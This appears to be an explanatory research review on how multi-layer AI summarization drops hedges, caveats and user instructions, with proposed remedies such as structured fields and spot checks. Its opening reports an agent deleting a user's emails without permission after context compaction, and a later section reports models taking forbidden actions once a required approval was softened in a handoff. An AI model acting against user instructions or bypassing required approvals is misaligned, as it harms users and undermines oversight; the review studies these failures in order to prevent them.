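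In a separate test, Wang and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest which emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterward, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the instruction. Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number to 13, so the agent sometimes disobeyed even when the instruction was in its context.

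To fix this, they kept instructions out of the summary. A second, small model read each message from the user, copied any lasting instruction into a separate list and added the list to the end of every summary. This preserved 90–95% of the instructions. Asking the summarizing model to preserve them was much less effective, and it kept fewer than 40% in the hardest set of conversations.

A list of caveats might work as well, but it would be harder to compile. The small model was fast because it read only the user's messages. A model listing caveats would have to read nearly everything, because caveats come from documents, tool results and other agents' reports.

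The alternatives that Salle and colleagues tried were less successful. One saved the complete history to a file and told the agent where to find it. This didn't improve results over ordinary summarizing, and on one benchmark it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24. These scores measured the finished work, so they don't show whether any agent went back to the file for a missing rule. In Liu's experiment, what helped was having the record in view while writing, which is different from having it saved on a disk.

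The studies seem to disagree about whether asking a model to preserve details helps. One added clause greatly reduced the losses in the mathematics problems, but requests to keep constraints or label what was verified did little elsewhere. The length of the source could explain the difference. A mathematics problem is a few sentences long, and the clause named exactly what to look for. When a request for "constraints" comes at the end of a 100,000-token history, the model has to find a sentence that was last relevant hours earlier.

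### Formats with no place for doubt

Agents often report in a fixed format so that the next agent or program can use the result directly. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a worker that must find out why a PDF is out of date and return the cause, the evidence for it and "one minimal fix". The evidence gives the coordinator something to check, but a worker that found two equally likely causes would have no obvious place to mention the second. The "unresolved" label in *HTN-Orchestrate* would let the worker signal that doubt, although a worker that only narrowly favoured one cause could still report "resolved".

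*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* gives a numerical example of the problem. An agent has to choose one of three search queries. In the first case the agent is nearly certain which to choose, and in the second the three queries are almost tied.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly certain | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Close to a tie | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The agent sends query 1 both times. One can measure how spread out the probabilities p are by their entropy,

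H = −Σ p log₂ p,

which is 0 when one option is certain and about 1.58 when three are equally likely. Here it is 0.33 in the first case and 1.58 in the second. The message itself is identical, so nothing that the next agent calculates from the message alone can tell the two cases apart. It may still discover that the query was a poor one when the search results come back, but by then it is judging the results and has no way to know about the other two queries.

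The paper then tests four ways of passing on the missing information. Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, answered each question 20 times using a web search. If its answers differed a lot in meaning, the question counted as uncertain. A predictor then had to identify the uncertain questions from what the model passed on. The middle column of the table gives the chance that the predictor ranked a random uncertain question above a random stable one. Guessing would score 0.5.

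| What the model passed on | Ranking | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the doubt in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The internal state, which is the set of numbers a model computes as it produces an answer, did best. A sentence about what is doubtful preserved more than a numerical score did, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who relies on written caveats.

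The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because about 79% of the questions were uncertain by the stricter of the paper's definitions. If the predictor used that definition, it could have matched the accuracy for words by answering "uncertain" every time. The ranking scores don't have this problem.

The result for numerical scores also depends on where the number comes from. A score calculated from the 20 answers would have identified the uncertain questions perfectly, because those answers determined which questions counted as uncertain. So the test shows that one kind of score carried little information, not that numbers are generally worse than words.

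The paper acknowledges that passing on internal states has practical drawbacks. Passing them on requires access to the inside of the model, and the receiving model must be able to use what it gets. A person at the top of the hierarchy can't read an internal state, so a model would eventually have to put the doubt back into words, and could lose it then.

*Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures a worker's uncertainty by sampling several answers to the same prompt, rather than relying on the worker to report its own doubt. The coordinator uses this measurement to decide what to do next. This could reveal the close choice among three queries, but it is much less likely to reveal a lost hedge, since a worker that reads "may reduce leaks" and writes "reduces leaks" every time will appear consistent.

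## What readers conclude when the qualifier is missing

A missing qualifier does harm only if the reader would have believed or done something different had it been included. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested this directly by giving one group a model-written summary with the source's hedges, giving another group the same summary without them, and comparing their decisions. The closest evidence comes from experiments on single sentences, chatbots' answers, and people's memory of an event they had watched.

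### How widely people read a research claim

The survey by Peters and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of deleting a hedge. It covered 192 laypeople, nearly all with a bachelor's degree, and 240 people with a graduate or professional degree, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each read 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent journal articles. Six were bare generics such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", six were in the past tense, and six were hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Across three versions of the survey, every conclusion appeared in all three forms. On five-point scales, people rated how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was, and its "impact", meaning how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

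On average, readers rated a generic statement without a hedge 0.30 points higher than a hedged one on how widely it applied, 0.14 higher on credibility and 0.07 higher on impact. So removing a hedge changes how people read a claim, but not by much. The kind of reader mattered at least as much. The table shows how far each group's ratings of generics differed from those of laypeople.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility | Impact |
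| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Biomedical researchers seem to supply some of the missing limits themselves. Peters and colleagues attribute this to knowledge of the field, because experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople. But the two groups of these experts had only 20 and 19 people, and one of them, the other scientists, rated generics 0.23 points lower than laypeople did. General scientific training could therefore still be part of the reason.

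Laypeople also responded less to qualifiers than psychologists did. The published coefficients imply that laypeople's ratings of how widely a conclusion applied fell by only about a quarter of a point when a generic statement was hedged or put in the past tense. Psychologists' ratings fell by about 0.4 points for a hedge and 0.7 for the past tense. Dropping the qualifier from a summary therefore changes laypeople's interpretation less, because they read the qualified version broadly too.

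Both chatbots rated generics as more widely applicable and much more credible than laypeople did, and changing the tense hardly affected their ratings. These ratings matter in layered systems, where another model often reads the digest. The higher ratings aren't always a mistake, since DeepSeek often justified a high rating by citing related findings, and a model may well know more of the literature than a layperson does.

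People saw each sentence without any context, and a high rating for "applies to all people" might mean only that they recognized how broad the sentence was, not that they believed it. The results for credibility and impact are harder to explain this way. They also fit earlier research, described in *How scientists communicate* (DeJesus, 2020), in which readers judged generic statements of findings more important than specific ones.

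### Hedged and plain answers from a chatbot

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured how much hedges in an AI's reply limit changes in people's beliefs. They showed 304 American adults 24 statements each, half factual and half matters of opinion. Participants rated their belief in each statement from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI's reply. Some replies had hedges such as "I'm not sure" or "might", some were plain, and some had emphatic phrases such as "undoubtedly".

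| Wording of the reply | Average move toward the AI's position | Moved away from the AI's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 22.7% |
| Plain | 15.6 points | 17.6% |
| Emphatic | 13.2 points | 17.5% |

(The last figure comes from the paper's counts. Its text gives 45.1%, which doesn't fit them.)

Plain replies moved people about 50% more than hedged ones did, and adding emphasis had no further effect. A summary that drops "may" therefore uses the most persuasive of the three wordings, with no boastful phrase to make readers wary.

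Wording had more effect on people whose initial beliefs were weak, and a director's beliefs about a pump seal probably are. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, use the term "belief offloading" for letting an AI system take over forming and maintaining one's beliefs. The paper is conceptual and doesn't show how often this happens, but someone who reads fifty digests a week has good reason to do it.

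The five-point difference may overstate the effect of losing an ordinary hedge. Some of the hedges in the experiment, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", were much stronger than "may", and they expressed the AI's own doubt instead of a source's. The AI was also right about every factual statement, so on those the hedges kept people from moving closer to the truth.

Hedges can make readers reluctant to rely on an AI's answer, which is useful when the answer may be wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with replies from a fictional AI search engine. When the replies began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but…", people had less confidence in the system and were less likely to agree with it. Wu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such phrases reduce reliance on wrong answers.

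Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people can tell which of a model's answers to trust. According to UC Irvine (2025), people shown a model's usual answers to 40 questions overestimated how accurate it was. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, using "I am not sure the answer is A" when confidence was low, people's estimates of its accuracy improved. Hedges help readers when they reflect how reliable a claim is. If a summarizer deletes some of them more or less arbitrarily, the wording no longer reflects that reliability.

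### Too many hedges, or hedges in the wrong place

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* most clearly shows what happens when hedges are misplaced. In this 2026 experiment, people decided turn by turn whether to accept an AI partner's contributions to a shared task. In one condition, the researchers added a hedge to every wrong turn and to no correct ones. In another, the system placed its own hedges, and 69% of the turns it hedged were wrong.

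| Who placed the hedges | Turns | Accepted with no hedges anywhere | Accepted in this condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | Wrong, hedged | 59% | 34% |
| Researchers | Correct, not hedged | 79% | 74% |
| System | Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| System | Correct, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| System | Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |

Accurate hedges helped a good deal, although people still accepted a third of the wrong turns that had one. The system's own hedges reduced acceptance of correct turns more than of wrong ones. The last row is the most relevant to summaries, because it suggests that once people have seen some hedges, they take the absence of one as a sign of confidence. If so, a digest that keeps half of its source's hedges could make the claims that lost theirs look safer than they would in a digest with no hedges. This is only a hypothesis, since the rise in that row was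 six points and none of the results for the system's own hedges was statistically significant.

Hedging everything doesn't solve the problem either. In the survey by Peters and colleagues, people could explain their preferences, and many disliked "might". One complained that it was "guarded to a point where it avoids stating anything at all". The favorite wording, "this study suggests", also limits the claim but attributes it to a study.

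In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found that people's checking of a model's output depended on how finely the model marked its uncertainty, and that some cues led people to rely on the model and its cues instead of checking for themselves. A hedge that survives in a summary may still not mean the same thing to everyone. USC Information Sciences Institute's *When Probably Isn't Enough* describes a comparison of 17 phrases, including "probable" and "little chance", in which models and people attached different probabilities to the words.

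### Why nobody notices the gap

A reader who sees "The new seal reduces leaks" in a digest would have to check the Harwick report to learn that a "may" is missing. The same sentence could describe a seal that engineers have tested for ten years. A misspelled name or an impossible date can make a reader suspicious of a digest, but dropping a hedge usually makes the digest read better.

Knowing that summaries lose hedges doesn't help a reader much. In the earlier worked example, each pass removed a fifth of the hedges and added a few new ones. Starting with 100 hedged claims and 100 unhedged ones, one pass leaves 118 claims without a hedge, of which 20 (17%) had one in the source. After five passes, 159 claims have no hedge, of which 65 (41%) had one in the source. Even a reader who knew these rates could only doubt every unhedged claim a little more. They couldn't tell which 65 had lost their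 hedges, and they would doubt the other 94 more than the source warrants.

Omissions can also depend on who is asking. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five models that write notes about their users and consult those notes later. In an earlier chat about a topic such as organizing a garage, the user made a passing remark that suggested anxiety about numbers or forms. The models nearly always recorded this as a trait. Four of the five then omitted decision-critical information 5 to 14 percentage points more often than in the baseline test. The remark itself may not explain most of that increase, since only DeepSeek clearly omitted more after the remark than after the same chat without it. Still, two colleagues who ask the same question could receive answers with different omissions, and neither would know unless they compared answers.

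Readers may act on a change in a summary that they could notice only by checking the source. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a study in which chatbots' summaries changed the sentiment of product reviews in 26.5% of cases, and reading the summaries made people keener to buy. This is some evidence that a change of tone affects decisions, although the summaries changed how favorable the reviews sounded, not how certain.

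### Checking a summary from memory

An experiment on memory gives people who know the original a reason to be careful about how they check a summary of it. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) first had two consumer AI systems write 20 summaries of short animated clips showing a red car hitting a pedestrian. Nineteen of the summaries failed to mention that the car hit anyone, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026).

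The researchers then tested 331 people, who watched a clip and read a summary of it one or two days later. According to SUN MEDIA's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the study, those who read an accurate summary remembered key details correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who read a misleading one. It made no difference whether people knew that an AI had written the summary, or how much they trusted AI.

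Part of that gap may exist because the accurate summaries refreshed people's memory of the clip. The misleading summaries also contained wrong details, so the experiment doesn't show how omissions alone affect memory. Nobody appears to have tested whether people who read "may" in a text still remember it two days later if they have since read a summary that uses "is". I would be surprised if people's memory of a hedge resisted a misleading summary better than their memory of a car accident.

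Even so, the result matters for anyone who approves a digest from memory. An engineer who read the Harwick report last week and now reads that the seal reduces leaks may come to remember the report that way and sign off on the digest in good faith. The check is much more useful if the engineer has the report open.

Reading only the digest, even carefully, helps only somewhat. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report. Errors in such a report distorted people's memory and perceptions of the incident. One of the two safeguards the team tested was having people actively review the report, and they describe the protection as partial.

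The size of the effect varies between studies. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes a study in which people who read a misleading summary had only slightly more false memories than those who did not, a difference that could have been due to chance. Talking with a misleading chatbot had a larger effect. The drop from 83.6% to 44.8% is therefore better treated as a possible effect of a wrong summary than as a typical one.

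## Ways to keep qualifiers through several layers

People who rely on layers of summaries can change the instructions, change what each layer receives, or check the results. Researchers have tested directly whether changing the instructions preserves hedges. They have tested most of the other remedies on facts, rules or source labels, so it is less clear how well those would preserve hedges such as "may".

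### Instructions to the model

Asking a model to be accurate can make it overgeneralize more. Peters and Chin-Yee compared a plain request for a summary with two other prompts. One included the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", and the other told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion. Twenty of the abstracts themselves had one.

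| Model | Plain | Step by step | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The same prompt can reduce generalized conclusions in one model and increase them in another. Overall, the accuracy prompt multiplied the odds of a generalized conclusion by 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The step-by-step prompt had no significant effect on average, but DeepSeek's count of generalized conclusions rose by 22 and LLaMA 3.3's fell by 13.

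Peters and Chin-Yee compare the result to people thinking more about a pink elephant when they try not to, though they stress that this is untested. A simpler possible explanation is that the instruction was too vague, since the word "inaccuracies" doesn't specifically refer to omitted qualifiers such as "within 90 days". They also recommend that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. That would almost certainly improve results on the score they use, which depends heavily on tense, but changing "reduces leaks" to "reduced leaks" doesn't make the claim more tentative.

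Instructions that mention uncertainty have done better. Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one after another, to their prompts for scientific sentences: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and don't change the certainty. With all three, the average distortion rate of their five smaller models fell from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewriting and from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrasing. Some of the remaining distortion is probably noise from the judge. Because the instructions were cumulative, the results don't show what the one about certainty would do alone.

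Du and colleagues tested a "guarded" prompt on their clinical documents, instructing the model to use only the source, add no diagnoses and keep uncertain statements uncertain. Each table cell shows the percentage with the plain prompt, then with the guarded one.

| Model and output | Keep their level (of survivors) | Become definite (of survivors) | Arrive intact (of all) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
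| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 43 → 63 | 42 → 25 | 24 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 46 → 63 | 38 → 24 | 23 → 39 |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 44 → 56 | 38 → 29 | 24 → 33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 34 → 43 | 45 → 40 | 11 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 39 → 46 | 43 → 37 | 18 → 22 |
| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 38 → 48 | 43 → 34 | 18 → 24 |

The guarded prompt raised the share of surviving statements that kept their level of certainty by 7 to 19 percentage points, and the summaries also included more of the statements. Under 2% of surviving statements became less certain, so the models didn't hedge everything in response. But some of the gain may come from the measurement, because a model told to stay close to the source will probably reuse more of the source's phrases, which the benchmark's word list covers better than everyday hedges.

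If each of three layers matched the best result and kept 62.5% of the levels it received, only 24% would reach the top unchanged. Real chains may do better because losses tend to slow after the first pass, but adding a sentence to the prompt is unlikely to be enough to preserve the qualifiers.

### Why balanced errors are still errors

The instruction about certainty also changed the direction of the errors that Belem and colleagues found. In paraphrases, the share of claims that became stronger fell from 26.7% to 19.4%. The share that became weaker fell only from about 24% to 21%, leaving the two errors about equally common. Belem and colleagues point out that this corrects the average level of certainty but doesn't preserve certainty in individual rewrites.

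Suppose a model changes one patient's "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" and another's "pneumonia" to "possible pneumonia". The average certainty of the two notes is unchanged, but the first patient may be treated unnecessarily and the second may be treated late. Errors that balance out in this way do less harm to a reader who only wants a general impression of fifty reports than to one who has to act on a particular claim.

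In a chain, adding as many hedges as are removed can be worse than mostly removing them. In the earlier worked example, 35 of 100 originally hedged claims had a hedge after five passes, compared with 6 of 100 originally unhedged ones, so a hedge in the final text was still evidence that the original claim was hedged. If each pass removed a fifth of the hedges, as before, but also added a hedge to a fifth of the unhedged claims, 54 of the originally hedged claims and 46 of the others would have one after five passes. The final text would have as many hedges as the source, but readers could infer almost nothing from them about which claims were originally hedged.

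### Separate fields

Another approach is to store the claim and its qualifiers in separate fields, so that a model can rephrase the claim without changing the qualifiers. Cao and Dou (2026) tested this in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. They passed each claim through five calls to small open models, each of which wrote a summary for the next. In some chains the models saw only the previous summary, and in others they received a record with fields for the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence and the history of its transmission.

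When one model handled all five stages, 62.7% of the plain-text claims still meant the same at the end, compared with 97.0% of those with fields. In a chain of five different models, the figures were 31.3% and 95.7%. The experiment doesn't show which field mattered. The fields might have helped simply because a model is more likely to copy a claim when it has a labeled slot. The researchers measured whether the whole claim kept its meaning and did not test whether words like "may" survived.

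The support status is a kind of status note, so the experiment gives some evidence about how well such notes survive. When one model handled every stage, 84–94% of the outputs at each stage kept the complete record they had received. Between 52% and 84% of the chains therefore kept it at every stage, depending on how the failures overlapped. In the mixed chain, Mistral 7B damaged the record in 35% of its outputs. An ordinary program that copied the fields from one layer to the next would avoid most of these failures.

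Fixed fields can also preserve the force of a caveat. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied invented office tasks in which one model noticed that an action lacked a required approval, another wrote a handoff, and a third acted on the handoff alone. In one example, the handoff mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the third model went ahead. Repeated compression weakened the requirement in 97.2% of handoffs. When the compression kept a fixed set of fields, the requirement was weakened in 27.8% of handoffs, and the third model never took a forbidden action.

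The researchers then repaired 64 damaged handoffs by adding four fields: a label marking the problem as a reason to stop, the missing approval, who could grant it, and what to do meanwhile. The share of runs in which the third model recognized the requirement rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Recognition was only 40.6% without the stop label, but stayed above 90% when any other single field was missing. This is partly because the third model was instructed to stop for an explicit blocker and not for a caveat. Still, a digest field that reads "Do not fit above 80 °C" is probably safer than one that reads "Some questions remain about high temperatures".

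A neatly structured field can also mislead because, as *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* points out, it can look as though someone has validated it. A single confidence score doesn't show why a claim is doubtful, either. A score of 0.6 could reflect a small sample, a supplier's interest in the result or a disagreement between two reports, and each calls for a different response. *GSAR* (2026) proposes a report format that partly addresses this by recording what type of evidence supports each claim, with references to that evidence.

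### Fixed terms in intelligence and medicine

Human organizations have used something like fields for years. For example, the US intelligence directive on analytic standards, Directive 203, has fixed terms for probability and separate statements of confidence. Medical reviewers use GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. They lower the rating for specific reasons, such as a high risk of bias, inconsistent results or too few patients, so a GRADE rating comes with an explanation that a bare score lacks.

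Ordinary hedges can weaken a little each time text passes through another model. A fixed vocabulary has the extra advantage that a program can detect any change, because the field can contain only one of a few terms. This is an inference from how facts behave in relays, since the experiments with fields did not use a fixed vocabulary.

Fixed terms help because people who know the directive's table use the same range for each word. The terms are still not very precise. "Likely" covers 25 percentage points in the directive, about as wide a range as English speakers gave a model's worded confidence. Other tables also set different ranges. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) draws on research into how people interpret such phrases and sets "unlikely" at 20–30%, while the directive sets it at 20–45%. An analyst following the directive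 can write "unlikely" to mean 40%, but a reader using the other table would take it as 30% at most. Giving the range next to the word avoids this misreading.

Neither system stops a later writer from deleting the term. In the 2002 public white paper on Iraq, the writers removed "we judge" and an entire dissent, and a table of probabilities would not have restored them. Cochrane reviews use GRADE, yet Cochrane's own plain-language summaries often failed to describe the limits of the evidence. That result doesn't measure the quality of the grades, but it suggests that a rating should stay with its finding as a separate item.

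### Going back to the source

Writing every digest from the original record, or restoring the original where something was missing, recovered much of the loss in the experiments on hidden rules and mathematics problems. Neither experiment tested hedges, and reading everything at every layer is a lot of work.

In *From Lossy to Verified*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a version that uses less computation, for agents that answer questions about long conversations. Each summary in the agent's memory linked to the pages it came from. A small router model decided whether the summaries were enough to answer a question or whether the agent should open the pages. The researchers wanted to prevent losses such as a "severe peanut allergy" being summarized as "dietary preferences".

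| What the agent read | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Summaries only | 75.5% |
| Summaries, and pages when the router asked for them | 85.1% |
| Pages every time | 87.3% |

The router recovered about four-fifths of the accuracy lost by relying on summaries, and the agent read 54% less text than when it always used the pages. The links helped a little. On questions the router sent to the pages, accuracy was 81.7% with links and 77.5% when the agent had to search for the right pages.

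Missing hedges would be harder for the router to detect. It caught 71.7% of the questions that needed the pages, but those questions were about facts, where a vague summary is a clue that something is missing. "The new seal reduces leaks" looks like a complete answer to whether the seal works, so a router would be unlikely to open the report. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, also got better answers, especially to questions about sources, by storing raw evidence separately from the claims it supports, but their tests were also about facts.

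Links can also help human readers. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) links an agent's conclusions to the actions, files and checks behind them, and demonstrates this on data analysis and coding. Such links speed up checking for a reviewer who has already decided to check, but they don't help a director who reads an unhedged sentence and sees no reason to click.

### A second model as checker

A checking model can compare every claim with its source, including claims that look fine. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* has ready-made questions for this, such as whether a summary has replaced "possible" with "likely" or turned one study's claim into a broad consensus.

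In a pilot test, Belem and colleagues' judge caught 91% of strengthened sentences and wrongly flagged 13% of unchanged ones. If 20 of the 100 claims in a digest had become stronger, a checker with those rates would flag about 18 of them, along with about 10 sound ones. A person could then review about 28 claims instead of 100. Real losses are probably harder to detect than the pilot's deliberate edits, so this rough estimate is optimistic.

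Other results show that checkers can easily err. On verification tasks in *Sci2Pol* (2025), a benchmark for turning research into policy briefs, leading models of the time tended to accept claims that merely sounded plausible, as most overstated claims do. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025), researchers reworded summaries without changing their meaning, and the scores from every automatic metric they tested changed to some extent.

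A checker can also be too strict. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a checklist for summaries of conversations that includes questions about certainty, conditions and exceptions. One round of revision was meant to relax some of the questions, but the share of faithful summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 54.9%. These figures cover the whole checklist, so the questions about qualifiers may not have caused the drop. Anyone who adds such a checker should measure how many good summaries it rejects, because a model that keeps rewriting until it passes may learn only to hedge more.

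The check should therefore look for added hedges as well as dropped ones. The scoring guide in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) has a separate label for summaries that include a claim but weaken it. Under that guide, if a document describes a study as having "confirmed" something, a faithful summary has to be equally firm, even if the claim is false.

### Training

Developers could also train models to keep qualifiers. Belem and colleagues suggest rewarding rewrites that preserve certainty, and Du and colleagues suggest training on their benchmark, but neither group has tried it.

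The closest success is in training models to express their own uncertainty. Eikema and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, measured how often they contradicted one another, and added a hedge that reflected the level of disagreement. They then trained small open models on these hedged answers. On a scale where 0.5 means the hedges are unrelated to the model's consistency and 1 means they match it perfectly, OLMo2 13B scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when the prompt asked for hedges, and 0.78 after training. The share of correct answers fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

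This shows that training can change how a model uses hedges far more than a prompt does. It doesn't show that the model would keep someone else's "may", and the training could even make that less likely. A model that has learned to hedge when its own answers vary might drop the hedge from a source's tentative claim if it repeats the claim the same way every time.

*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) addresses summarization more directly. The researchers trained models on summaries in which incorrect words were marked, and the models' summaries became more faithful. One could also mark places where a summary says "is" and the source says "may be", but this wouldn't work for caveats the summary leaves out, because there are no words to mark.

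### One claim through three layers

Suppose a worker agent reads the Harwick report on pump seals. A regional coordinator combines it with a report from a second plant, Marlow, and a head-office coordinator writes the director's digest. A Harwick engineer added a note that a mild winter may explain the drop in leaks. Marlow tested 30 pumps, all below 80 °C, and its engineers checked their own figures.

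| Field | Worker's record | Regional record | Director's digest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | The new seal may reduce leaks in cooling pumps | Unchanged | The new seal may reduce leaks |
| Certainty | Possible (source: "may") | Possible | Shown by "may" |
| Scope | 12 pumps, Harwick, one winter | 42 pumps, two plants, one winter | 42 pumps, two plants, one winter |
| Source | Manufacturer, with link | Manufacturer for 12 pumps, Marlow's engineers for 30, with links | Maker's figures for 12 pumps, with links |
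| Checks | None yet | 30 pumps checked, 12 not | 12 pumps unchecked |
| Dissent and exceptions | Failed in the only pump above 80 °C; one engineer credits the mild winter | Both copied | Both shown |

The director would read:

> The new seal may reduce leaks, based on 42 pumps at two plants over one winter. It failed in the only pump above 80 °C. The maker's figures for 12 pumps are unchecked, and one engineer credits the mild winter.

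A program copies the fields upward, and the models write only the sentences. But a coordinator needs some freedom to raise the certainty, because the same result from ten independent plants is better evidence than a result from one. A rule against ever raising it would leave the director with too many hedges. Sun and colleagues suggest recording a change in a judgment and the reason for it. Here the regional coordinator could change "possible" to "likely" if it recorded why and kept the original value.

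The weak point is the worker's entry. If the worker writes "likely" where the report has "may", the fields will carry that mistake through every later layer.

The main drawback is length. The entry takes about 35 words, so a 500-word digest has room for only 14 like it. The models in the lower layers can easily exchange full records, so length is mostly a problem for the director.

Showing every field for every claim would also make the important ones hard to find, and it might put readers off sound claims, as the AI partner's misplaced hedges seemed to do. A sensible rule is to show whatever could change the decision and leave the rest behind the link. If the coordinator has information showing that a company has no hot pumps, the digest could omit the failure above 80 °C. Otherwise, the exception should stay.

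### Estimating the loss with spot checks

The director's office can estimate how often its digests drop important qualifiers by comparing a random sample of their claims with the original reports. If it checks 60 claims and finds that 9 have lost a qualifier that mattered, the estimated loss rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 26%. Narrowing that interval to about five percentage points either way would take roughly 200 claims. Even if none of the 60 claims had lost a qualifier, the true rate could still be nearly 5%.

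The checkers should ask whether a change in wording could affect a decision, because people often disagree about whether one sentence sounds more certain than another. They should count claims that became too weak as well as those that became too strong. Reading the records passed between layers shows which layer caused each error. If most errors began with the workers, more accurate copying by the layers above would not fix them.

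Sampling from the digest can't reveal a report or warning that never reached it, so the office has to draw caveats at random from the original reports and check how many reached the digest. Someone still has to judge which of the missing caveats the director needed.

Planted reports would make some of this take less work. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tests models with texts containing many narrow claims, such as a 12% rise among retail clients in one region during one quarter, to see whether a summary reports the rise as if it were global. An office could slip a few such reports into the workers' queue each week, as long as it removed them before the director read the digest. Because the office would know which qualifiers went in, it could trace them through every layer without rereading the sources. The planted reports would have to resemble the real ones, or the loss rate measured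 on them would not apply to real reports.
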